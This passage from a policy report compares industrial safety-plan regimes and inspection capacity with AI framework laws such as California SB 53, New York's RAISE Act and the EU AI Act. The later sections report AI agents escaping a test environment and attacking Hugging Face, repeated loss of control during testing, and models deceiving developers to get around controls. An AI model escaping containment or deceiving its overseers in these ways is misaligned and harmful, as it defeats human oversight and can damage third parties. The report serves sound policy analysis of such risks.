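Research on pollution is a better guide than accident reports to how often plans turn into paperwork, because it compares large numbers of ordinary plants.

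Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 states that adopted planning laws like Massachusetts's for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. She compared changes at plants subject to the laws with changes at other plants, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants nationwide. This removes much of the effect of national trends, such as a recession or cleaner technology. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others and were more likely to use fewer toxic chemicals in the first place.

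The extra reduction was roughly 30 percent, which is large for laws that mostly did not require plants to carry out their plans. But it was detectable for only about six years after a law took effect. Plants may have found the cheap improvements in their first few plans and had few left to find. Managers may have stopped taking the exercise seriously. Plants elsewhere may also have caught up. The explanation matters for policy, because another round of planning that finds nothing new is wasteful if the cheap improvements are gone, but negligent if managers have stopped taking it seriously. The duration alone does not show which explanation is right.

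The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could lead a plant to count its releases more carefully and report higher figures, or to understate them, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Plants that use less than a threshold quantity of a chemical don't have to report it, so a small cut in use can remove the whole release from the data. In a later study, Bennear estimated that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

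Even with these caveats, her study is the best evidence that compulsory planning can do more than produce documents. It is also consistent with the complaint of many Massachusetts managers that the planning was largely paperwork. If one plant in five found a large saving and the other four found nothing, average releases would fall and most managers would still be right about their own plants. The result applies best to problems like wasted solvent, where a firm can save money by acting, and much less to a rare explosion that would mostly hurt the neighbours.

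In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when firms keep promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the EPA under a policy that reduces penalties for firms that look for, disclose and correct them. Krawiec distrusts this kind of penalty reduction, so the study is a useful test of her argument.

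Some plants kept their promises. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

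The least intuitive finding is that specific threats, unlike frequent inspection, were not associated with kept promises. A firm that promises reform under threat may only want the threat to go away, while one that volunteers may already have meant to improve. The study cannot completely separate these motives from the effect of the threat itself. The result for poor compliers is more awkward for regulators, who often ask a firm for a new plan precisely because it ignored the old one.

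### Signs that a plan has become paperwork

An outsider can look for several signs of cosmetic compliance without being able to judge the engineering. Each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Details belong to another place or firm | Walruses in the Gulf | Firms share a contractor and a sound template |
| The firm calls the analysis finished while hazards remain open | The Nimrod safety case | The open items are minor and have dates and owners |
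| Nobody has demonstrated a promised capability | Recovery of nearly 500,000 barrels a day | A full test would be dangerous or impossible |
| Risk grades fall just below the level that would trigger a cost or a duty | Snap's "medium" grades | The safeguards really do reduce the risk |
| The people doing the work don't know what the plan requires of them | Boeing employees and their safety management system | They follow good procedures under another name |
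| Audit findings concern missing signatures and dates, and rarely equipment | Hypothetical | The equipment is in good order |

Another sign that a plan has become paperwork is that it only grows. After each accident or audit somebody adds a form, and few people want to be responsible for deleting one. *Decluttering Safety*, a paper on construction from RMIT, an Australian university, notes that critics have called modern safety systems duplicative, impractical and ill-fitting. Construction employs about 9 percent of Australia's workers but accounted for 23 percent of its work-related deaths in 2023, despite decades of such systems. Building work is dangerous anyway, so these figures don't show that the paperwork caused any deaths. But completing many forms does leave supervisors less time to inspect the site.

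The most revealing question to ask a firm is probably when its plan last made it do something it would rather not have done, such as delay a job, buy a part or turn down a contract. Even a working system will often change only the document, as most of HSE's objections to early offshore safety cases did. A firm that can't give one example after several years may have been very safe from the start, but it should be able to show why.

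## What a regulator needs to check a plan against practice

A firm can easily say that it once delayed a job or bought a new part because of its safety plan. A regulator usually has to visit the site to check that claim, and an American chemical plant may go decades without a thorough official inspection.

Officials have three separate tasks: finding out whether a plan exists, judging whether it is good enough, and checking whether people follow it.

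| Task | Staff and expertise | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plan exist? | Clerks with a reliable list of covered firms | The document, or a signed declaration | To penalise firms that have none |
| Is it adequate? | Specialists who could have written it | The analysis behind it and the people who did the analysis | To demand changes or refuse permission |
| Do people follow it? | Inspectors who know the process and have time to watch it | The site, without notice; repair records; workers in private | To stop dangerous work at once |

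A regulator equipped to assess a safety plan may be unable to check whether workers follow it. For example, a specialist who accepts a good analysis at a desk doesn't learn whether the night shift reads the permits.

Regulators can struggle even to identify the plants that have failed to file a plan. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2009) told the agency to improve its controls for identifying plants that held regulated chemicals but had filed no risk management plan. *EPA Inspector General Rips Risk Management Plan Follow-Up* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2009) reports that many of the audited plants had not filed one.

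OSHA receives no plans, so it has to estimate how many plants its standard covers. It starts with EPA's database and makes adjustments. For example, it adds a quarter of the number of plants in EPA's strictest category to account for flammable substances that EPA doesn't regulate. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Standard* (2026) estimates that the standard covers 8,970 plants, excluding those in California, Delaware and New Jersey. The American Chemistry Council objected that the two agencies' thresholds differ too much for this method. OSHA agreed that more data would help but said it knew of no better source.

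### Hours to judge a plan, years between visits

Britain's offshore regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published figures for how long it takes to assess a safety case, the plan an operator must submit. HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2015) gives 133 hours for a simple gas platform that normally has nobody on board, 281 for a drilling rig, and 1,110 for a floating production vessel of a novel design. The last figure equals five specialists working full-time for six weeks. HSE warns that a poor safety case takes longer.

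A typical HSE inspection then takes three inspectors about ten days each, and an installation receives zero to two a year. Nuclear plants get much closer attention. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, who read the operators' logs and watch them work every day. From 1988, its policy was to assign each site one more resident than it had reactors (NRC staff paper, 1999). When the commissioners suspended that policy, one of them voted for the change on the condition that every site keep at least two residents. Even so, the cut contributed to the NRC's trouble completing its routine inspections in 2002.

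OSHA made 133 process-safety inspections in 2017 and 231 in 2018, according to Chemical Safety Board (CSB) figures. For 8,970 plants, that works out to one inspection per plant every 67 years at the 2017 rate, or every 39 years at the 2018 rate. Even at the 2018 rate, a plant picked at random has about a 77 percent chance of going a decade without an inspection. Each plant must audit itself every three years, so it would complete 13 self-audits for every OSHA inspection. The true interval between inspections is probably shorter, because the totals may leave out states that run their own programmes.

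EPA's figures are harder to interpret. Its *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports 472 "compliance monitoring activities" on chemical accidents in the 2025 fiscal year. That is one per plant every 24 years for the 11,329 plants in the database, but the total also covers other laws and may include work done from a desk. EPA counted only 133 Risk Management Program inspections in the first three quarters of the previous fiscal year, a pace of one per plant every 64 years.

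| Regime | Capacity | What one site can expect |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | At least two resident inspectors per site | Daily observation |
| British offshore (2015) | About 30 inspector-days per visit | None to two visits a year |
| OSHA chemical standard (2018) | 231 inspections for about 8,970 plants | One in about 39 years |
| EPA chemical programme (2025) | 472 checks of all kinds for 11,329 plants | One in about 24 years, at best |
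| US offshore, Gulf of Mexico (2010) | 55 inspectors for about 3,000 production facilities | One inspector shared by about 54 facilities |
| FAA aircraft certification | About 400 engineers; Boeing alone has at least 40,000 | No meaningful interval |

These visits also differ in depth. *Happening Now -- EPA RMP & EPCRA Actively Inspecting*, advice to clients from the law firm Stoel Rives, says that an EPA team of three or four typically spends two or three days on site in the Pacific Northwest. That is 6 to 12 inspector-days, compared with HSE's 30, though HSE's figure probably includes preparation and writing up.

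OSHA has tried more thorough inspections. Before the Texas City explosion, it had concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, and only a limited number of its inspectors had the training to examine a process plant effectively, the CSB found. Afterwards it inspected every eligible refinery under federal jurisdiction and found a significant number of hazards, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. But one refinery inspection could take more than 1,000 hours, more than 45 times the 22-hour average for an ordinary safety inspection (ISHN's *OSHA to conduct 1000 fewer inspections in 2014*).

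The refinery programme ended in 2011. For chemical plants, OSHA chose to do more inspections but make them shorter, and an OSHA presentation described them as "not comprehensive". An agency has a reason to avoid long inspections if Congress judges it by how many it does. OSHA's *2019 Enforcement Summary* describes an attempt to correct this incentive by giving complex inspections extra weight in the totals.

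If OSHA visited every covered plant once every three years, and each visit took as long as HSE's offshore visits (about 222 hours), it would make 2,990 visits a year, taking roughly 664,000 hours. The NRC has assumed that one full-time inspector does 1,500 hours of inspecting a year, according to RadWaste Monitor. At that rate, OSHA would need about 440 inspectors for this one standard. Many of the plants are fairly simple, so a sensible programme could probably manage with fewer.

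Inspecting the most dangerous sites helps more than the averages suggest. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that, among uninspected plants, high-risk ones were more than five times as likely to have an accident as the others. More than half of the high-risk plants had never been inspected, including 162 where a worst-case accident could affect more than 100,000 people each, according to EHS Today's *EPA Inspector General*.

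Regular coverage is possible in some fields. EPA expects officials to inspect a fifth of the large producers of hazardous waste each year (EPA Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data*, 2026). Between 2020 and 2024, EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 sites, or 81 percent, and found violations at 85 percent of those they visited (E&E News' *Watchdog*). These inspections are presumably simpler than a refinery's, but it also matters that the waste programme, unlike the chemical accident programme, has a fixed inspection interval and that states do much of the work. Only nine states had taken on the chemical accident programme by 2009.

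### Paying for experts and keeping them independent

HSE charges offshore operators by the hour for assessing their safety cases and inspecting their installations. Process Engineering's *HSE set to charge oil and offshore industry for safety work* (2000) reported that when the charges began in 1999, HSE said they would not change its approach. The rate was £262 an hour from April 2023, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. At that rate, assessing the novel production vessel's safety case would cost its operator about £291,000, and a 30-day inspection would cost about £58,000. An operator therefore saves money by submitting a clear case that takes HSE less time to assess.

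An agency may become reluctant to upset the firms that pay its fees, especially if they can switch to another regulator. American savings banks could once choose between federal regulators by changing their type of charter. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was notably lenient with it. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later. British offshore operators can't switch from HSE to another regulator, so hourly fees seem much safer there, though operators can still press for fewer hours. The NRC, which also bills plants for inspectors' time, lists lower fees among the benefits of a policy that reduces inspectors' travel.

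Higher pay helps a regulator compete for engineers. After Deepwater Horizon, Congress let the offshore regulator pay some of them up to 25 percent above the normal federal scale. Higher pay may also make officials less eager to please a future employer. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that one offshore inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. But good pay doesn't guarantee good supervision. The OCC has its own pay scale, and its examiners still didn't analyse JPMorgan's reports of broken risk limits.

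A regulator can also borrow engineers from industry. They know the current equipment, which career officials may not, but they expect to return to the firms they are judging. Using them to explain a process is less risky than letting them decide whether it is safe, and they should not work on their own employer's plans. Boeing's delegated employees are a more extreme case of the same tradeoff between expertise and independence.

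Inspectors stationed permanently at a plant can lose their objectivity. The NRC moved its resident inspectors after five years, and its staff reported that this appeared to have helped keep them objective (NRC, 1997). But the staff were considering extending the period to seven years, because a new inspector needs time to learn what the previous one knew about the plant.

### The Gujarat experiment

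If the state cannot hire enough inspectors, it can require firms to pay private auditors, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

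Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had hired auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. As safeguards, the rules limited an auditor to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator bar anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

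The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
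- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks more closely earned more.

A fairly small number of repeat checks can make cheating risky. If each false reading has a 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked.

At the plants under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of readings for particles in smoke were over the legal limit, while repeat checks found that 59 percent were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant, often placing them just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

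Average pollution at the plants with the new arrangement fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It seldom issued a closure warning or ordered a power cut-off when a plant was slightly over the limit, but it did one or the other more than 70 percent of the time when a plant was more than ten times over. Better information therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked these penalties. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

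Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much random assignment would achieve without repeat checks or central payment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might collude with the auditors.

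The method may not work as well for safety plans. Engineers who measure the same chemical at the same pipe ten days apart can expect similar results, but two competent specialists can honestly disagree about the same hazard analysis, so a difference between them doesn't show that the first was lenient. Repeat checks should work better for questions about practice, such as whether someone tested a relief valve or finished a repair. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, which a small or new industry may lack. Where auditors need months to learn how a firm works, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for several years at a time.

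### Reports from workers

Workers can often see that work no longer follows the plan long before an inspector arrives. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer for the company that ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, noticed that crews routinely moved all of a reactor's fuel into its storage pool during refuelling. The plant's safety documents were based on crews normally moving about a third. He took the problem to the NRC after failing to get it resolved inside the company. His report gave NRC staff a reason to act on a practice they had known about for years and had not stopped.

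Fraud cases give some idea of how often workers expose problems. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. Employees' share was much higher in health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers. Safety problems may differ, since a worker may notice a leaking valve more easily than false accounts but may have no prospect of a reward for reporting it.

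A worker's report is useful only if somebody can follow it up. The NRC has teams that assess how serious and well-founded each allegation is. In Oregon, a complaint can prompt a process-safety inspection, but the state agency typically aims for only about ten such inspections a year, according to NASP's *What to Expect from an OSHA PSM Investigation*. Workers also need protection from retaliation, and this includes contractors, whom a site can stop hiring. Workers cannot report a danger that nobody has recognised, such as the risk of the warehouse explosion at Toulouse.

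### Whether a small regulator is worse than none

In May 2026 OSHA had six inspectors for 60,000 workplaces in West Virginia (Insurance Journal, *OSHA Has 6 Inspectors for 60,000 West Virginia Workplaces*, 2026). A regulator this small might do more harm than good if people assumed from its existence that someone had checked the plans. Neighbours might worry less, and judges might credit a firm for a plan that no specialist had read.

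Officials approved oil spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which do not live there. This supports the argument that a weak regulator can be worse than none. But without a regulator, the companies could have drilled with no plan at all, so although the approvals were worthless, they were not clearly worse than nothing. No study seems to have compared similar industries with a weak regulator and with none.

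However, the state planning laws that Bennear studied reduced toxic releases even though most did not require plants to carry out their plans. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and gave most audit reports only a token review, but the worst polluters still responded once auditors began reporting more honestly, because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

The argument is therefore much stronger against a small regulator that formally accepts plans than against one that does not vouch for them. OSHA failed seriously by neglecting refineries before the Texas City refinery explosion, but it had never told anyone that BP's hazard analysis was sound.

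A regulator with few staff can also get reliable information by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of plants. Suppose it oversees 1,000 plants and has the staff for 50 thorough visits a year. If it skims and approves all 1,000 plans, it learns little about practice. If it instead visits 50 plants at random and finds that 15 are ignoring their plans, it can estimate that about 30 percent of all the plants are, give or take 13 percentage points. It should publish that estimate along with the number of plants it did not visit, so that people don't assume it has checked every plan on file.

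## How the AI framework laws compare with the older regimes

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law provides for no inspections, so if a developer stops following its framework, officials will usually have to hear about it from the developer, an employee, another company or the press.

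### The laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. An analysis for the California Assembly says SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030.

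The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to another California Assembly analysis. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally.

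Under SB 53, each developer sets its own thresholds. One company might require extra safeguards once a model can help a skilled hacker, and another only once a model can break into a well-defended network unaided. Both would comply, because the law sets no fixed limit comparable to the minimum temperature that food safety rules set for a cooked hamburger.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer is following its framework. The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model that includes a summary of its risk assessment. It must also regularly send its assessment of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The California Legislature exempted those assessments and incident reports from the public records law, so the public cannot demand them. SB 53 protects employees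 who report certain dangers or violations from retaliation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. It also creates an oversight office inside New York's financial regulator.

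The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. One way to comply is to sign a voluntary code of practice, under which developers write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office with a report on each model. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies that signed such a code as compliant with the state's own rules, but the legislature did not adopt that general exemption.

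| Regime | What must the plan contain? | Must an official accept it? | Is breaking it an offence? | Who checks practice? | Must the firm fix known faults? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants (OSHA) | Hazard analysis, written procedures | No | Yes, for procedures | The firm; OSHA rarely | Yes, "as soon as possible" | Fines |
| EU chemical plants (Seveso, upper tier) | Proof of necessary measures | No, but officials must examine it | Depends on national law | National inspectors | Yes | Closure |
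| British offshore oil | Safety case | Yes | Yes | HSE and a verifier | Yes, if reasonably practicable | Prosecution, shutdown |
| US offshore oil | Management system | No | Yes | Outside auditor every three years; BSEE | Yes, to a dated plan | Fines, disqualification |
| US nuclear plants | Safety analysis, quality programme | Yes, at licensing | Yes | Resident inspectors | Yes, "promptly" | Fines, shutdown |
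| US meat plants | Hazards, limits, monitoring | No | Yes | Inspectors every working day | Yes | Withdrawal of inspectors |
| Large US banks' resolution plans | How to wind the bank up | No, but regulators can reject it | Not applicable | Two agencies review the plan | Yes, by a deadline | Limits on growth |
| US aircraft makers | Safety management system | The plan for introducing it | Yes | FAA and delegated staff | Yes | Fines, loss of delegated powers |
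| EU data protection | Risks and safeguards | No | No general duty | Authorities, often after a complaint | Only under other duties | Up to 2% of turnover |
| New York cybersecurity | Programme based on a risk assessment | No | Yes, for required safeguards | State examiners | Must list gaps and a timetable | Fines |
| **California SB 53** | Ten topics; firm sets thresholds | No | Yes | Nobody routinely | No express duty | Up to $1 million per violation |
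| **New York RAISE Act** | Much the same | No | Yes | New office; no fixed inspections | No express duty | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **EU general-purpose models** | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No, but signatories file it | Only if it breaks the Act's own duties | AI Office can test models | Yes, for systemic risks | Up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal |

The American AI laws have stronger publication requirements than most of the older regimes. Anyone can read a developer's framework and compare it with what the company does, whereas nobody outside BP could read the hazard analysis for Texas City. California also explicitly requires developers to follow their frameworks, while European data protection law contains no general duty to follow an impact assessment.

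Neither California nor New York requires an official to accept a developer's framework, sets a minimum level of safety or sends inspectors at fixed intervals. The closest older regime is probably OSHA's standard for chemical plants, except that the state AI laws require developers to publish their frameworks online and have no inspection programme. The EU requires developers to mitigate risk, which the American laws do not, and it can test a model or order its withdrawal, but developers don't need anyone's agreement before release.

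SB 53's incident reporting rules are also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly (2025). But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into another company's servers without the law clearly requiring its developer to tell the state. An aviation-style system would collect such events as near misses.

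### An early dispute over wording

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The group said OpenAI had left out safeguards that the framework required at that level. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance".

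OpenAI argued in its defence that its framework was ambiguously worded. The company read it as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think this one could. Fortune reported that the state justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The watchdog could make the accusation only because OpenAI had to publish its framework, which is a point in the law's favour. The dispute also showed a weakness of not requiring a regulator to accept the framework. An HSE assessor who found an ambiguous sentence in an offshore safety case could make the operator clarify it before work began. In California the developer is the first to interpret its own wording, and the meaning may stay unsettled unless the Attorney General sues.

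### Changing the plan

Under SB 53, a developer can also rewrite its framework without permission, even to make it weaker. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the old version, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the world could become less safe because less careful developers would continue.

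That argument may be right, but the pledge was meant for situations where keeping it would be hard. The pledge may never have been legally binding, since Anthropic treats the policy as voluntary and had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. Still, SB 53 would have let the company make the same change to that binding framework.

Process safety rules require companies to review changes before making them. Before removing an alarm, for example, a refinery's staff must consider what could go wrong. British offshore operators and American nuclear operators need official approval before making some changes. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer could apparently drop a test, release a model the next day and wait four weeks to publish its reasons for dropping the test.

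Some of this freedom may be justified, because developers learn a lot about their models in a year and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer. Coglianese had the same worry about enforcing ambitious plans. But requiring developers to publish a change and their reasons *before* it takes effect would add little burden and would give outsiders time to object.

### The fines

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the largest developers. Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion. At $40 billion, SB 53's maximum would be 0.0025 percent of a year's revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation would be 0.0075 percent. The EU's ceiling is 3 percent, which would be about $1.2 billion.

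The total penalty could rise if a court found many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. Thirty days without a promised safeguard might count as one violation or thirty. After Texas City, OSHA could fine BP for each day it left a hazard uncorrected.

Bad publicity, lost customers and the threat of stricter laws may well deter a developer more than the fine does. All three depend on people finding out about a breach, so the reporting duties matter more than one would expect from the size of the fine.

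### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, which seemed an obvious occasion to use SB 53.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and no separate claim under SB 53. But it accuses OpenAI of the kind of conduct that a duty to follow one's own safety plan is meant to prevent. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

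The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as misleading ones, so the state could still argue a breach of SB 53 within that claim. But the state has good reasons to lead with the older laws. SB 53 provides only for fines, while the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 also makes only the published framework binding, and an internal policy may promise more.

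IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on roughly that basis.

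OpenAI says the suit seems to single it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company cites its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and says it will keep sharing information with the state. No court has ruled on these claims.

Other lawmakers may learn most from the case's dispute over information. The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. A state with a right to every loss-of-control report would not have had to argue over subpoenas, and BP's audit files show what an authority can miss without that right.

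### Who would do the checking

In California, the Office of Emergency Services, better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, receives the reports, and the Attorney General enforces the law. In November 2025 the Attorney General announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These hires are only a small start if they also have to enforce the state's other AI laws.

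New York's office will be housed alongside financial examiners who already know how to catch a false certification but are not experts on AI models. The EU's AI Office had around 125 staff in 2025, but they also promote European AI and oversee other parts of the AI Act.

These agencies have one advantage over OSHA in that they oversee very few companies. If ten developers each released four major models a year, and each release took as long to assess as HSE allows for a novel offshore production vessel (1,110 hours), the work would take 44,400 hours a year. That would require about 30 specialists working 1,500 hours each. They would be expensive and hard to recruit, but OSHA would need about 440 inspectors to visit its chemical plants every three years.

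AI companies and government are recruiting from the same small pool of people. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group joined OpenAI.

California may instead rely on private auditors. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, require auditors to register with the state and allow the state to credential "independent verification organizations". An auditor may not check its own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would likely impair its objectivity. But according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires a developer to have an audit. An audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, so California will have to watch for firms buying compliance programmes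 mainly for their value in court, a problem Krawiec described.

### The November proposals

Newsom wanted more than this. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents defeating security controls and attempts to make bioweapons with AI as part of the background to his recent actions. The order sped up the auditor laws and convened four outside experts to advise on stronger laws. Their recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would fill most of the gaps in SB 53.

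- **Standards.** The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, in place of leaving these to each company.
- **Verification.** Licensed outside organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- **Shutdown.** Developers would have to show that they can shut down a model, and officials could order them to do it in an emergency.
- **Automated AI research.** Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

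The verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would be a large improvement on SB 53, provided the state reads the findings and acts on them. The OCC had JPMorgan's reports of broken risk limits and did not act on them.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning verifiers to developers. Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The Gujarat experiment that made pollution auditors more honest assigned the auditors but also paid them centrally, while in California the companies would apparently still pay the fees.

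A shutdown order would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. It would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. This is closer to the power European authorities have over chemical plants than to OSHA's, since OSHA generally has to go to court before it can stop dangerous work. It also revives an idea from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

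None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Governor of California describes the approach in Washington as mostly voluntary.

Ziosi and colleagues make the best case for starting with a law as light as SB 53. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose their practices produces evidence for better rules later, while officials gain the means to check the companies' claims. John Bailey, in an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, also defends mandated transparency as the right start.

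This seems reasonable as a defence of the 2025 law, because nobody knew enough in 2025 to write an AI rule as specific as a cooking temperature, but it is a weaker argument for leaving the law alone. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up independent assessment and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The November recommendations would cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. That will help only if the legislature also broadens the definition of an incident, because a loss of control that hurts nobody may not be reportable under the current one.

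## Where the comparison with AI fails, and the replies

People who want AI developers to write safety plans often point out that operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms already do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) spell out this reasoning for safety cases: safety-critical industries use them, and those industries' techniques can help with frontier AI, so AI developers should use them too. They add that the argument fails if developers borrow the name but none of the techniques.

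It also fails if AI lacks whatever made the techniques work elsewhere. For self-written plans in general, the argument from precedent needs roughly six premises:

1. The firm understands its hazard well enough to plan against it.
2. The hazard changes slowly enough for the plan to stay valid.
3. Accidents and near misses show where plans are wrong.
4. The hazard stays at a site or in a product.
5. The hazard does not react to being tested.
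6. The state can inspect the work and stop it.

The older industries did not fully satisfy these premises either, so a difference counts against the comparison only if AI satisfies them clearly less well.

### Whether developers understand the hazard

Meat processors know what temperature kills *E. coli*, but Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI developers know far less about their own hazards than their frameworks suggest. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and believe that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster.

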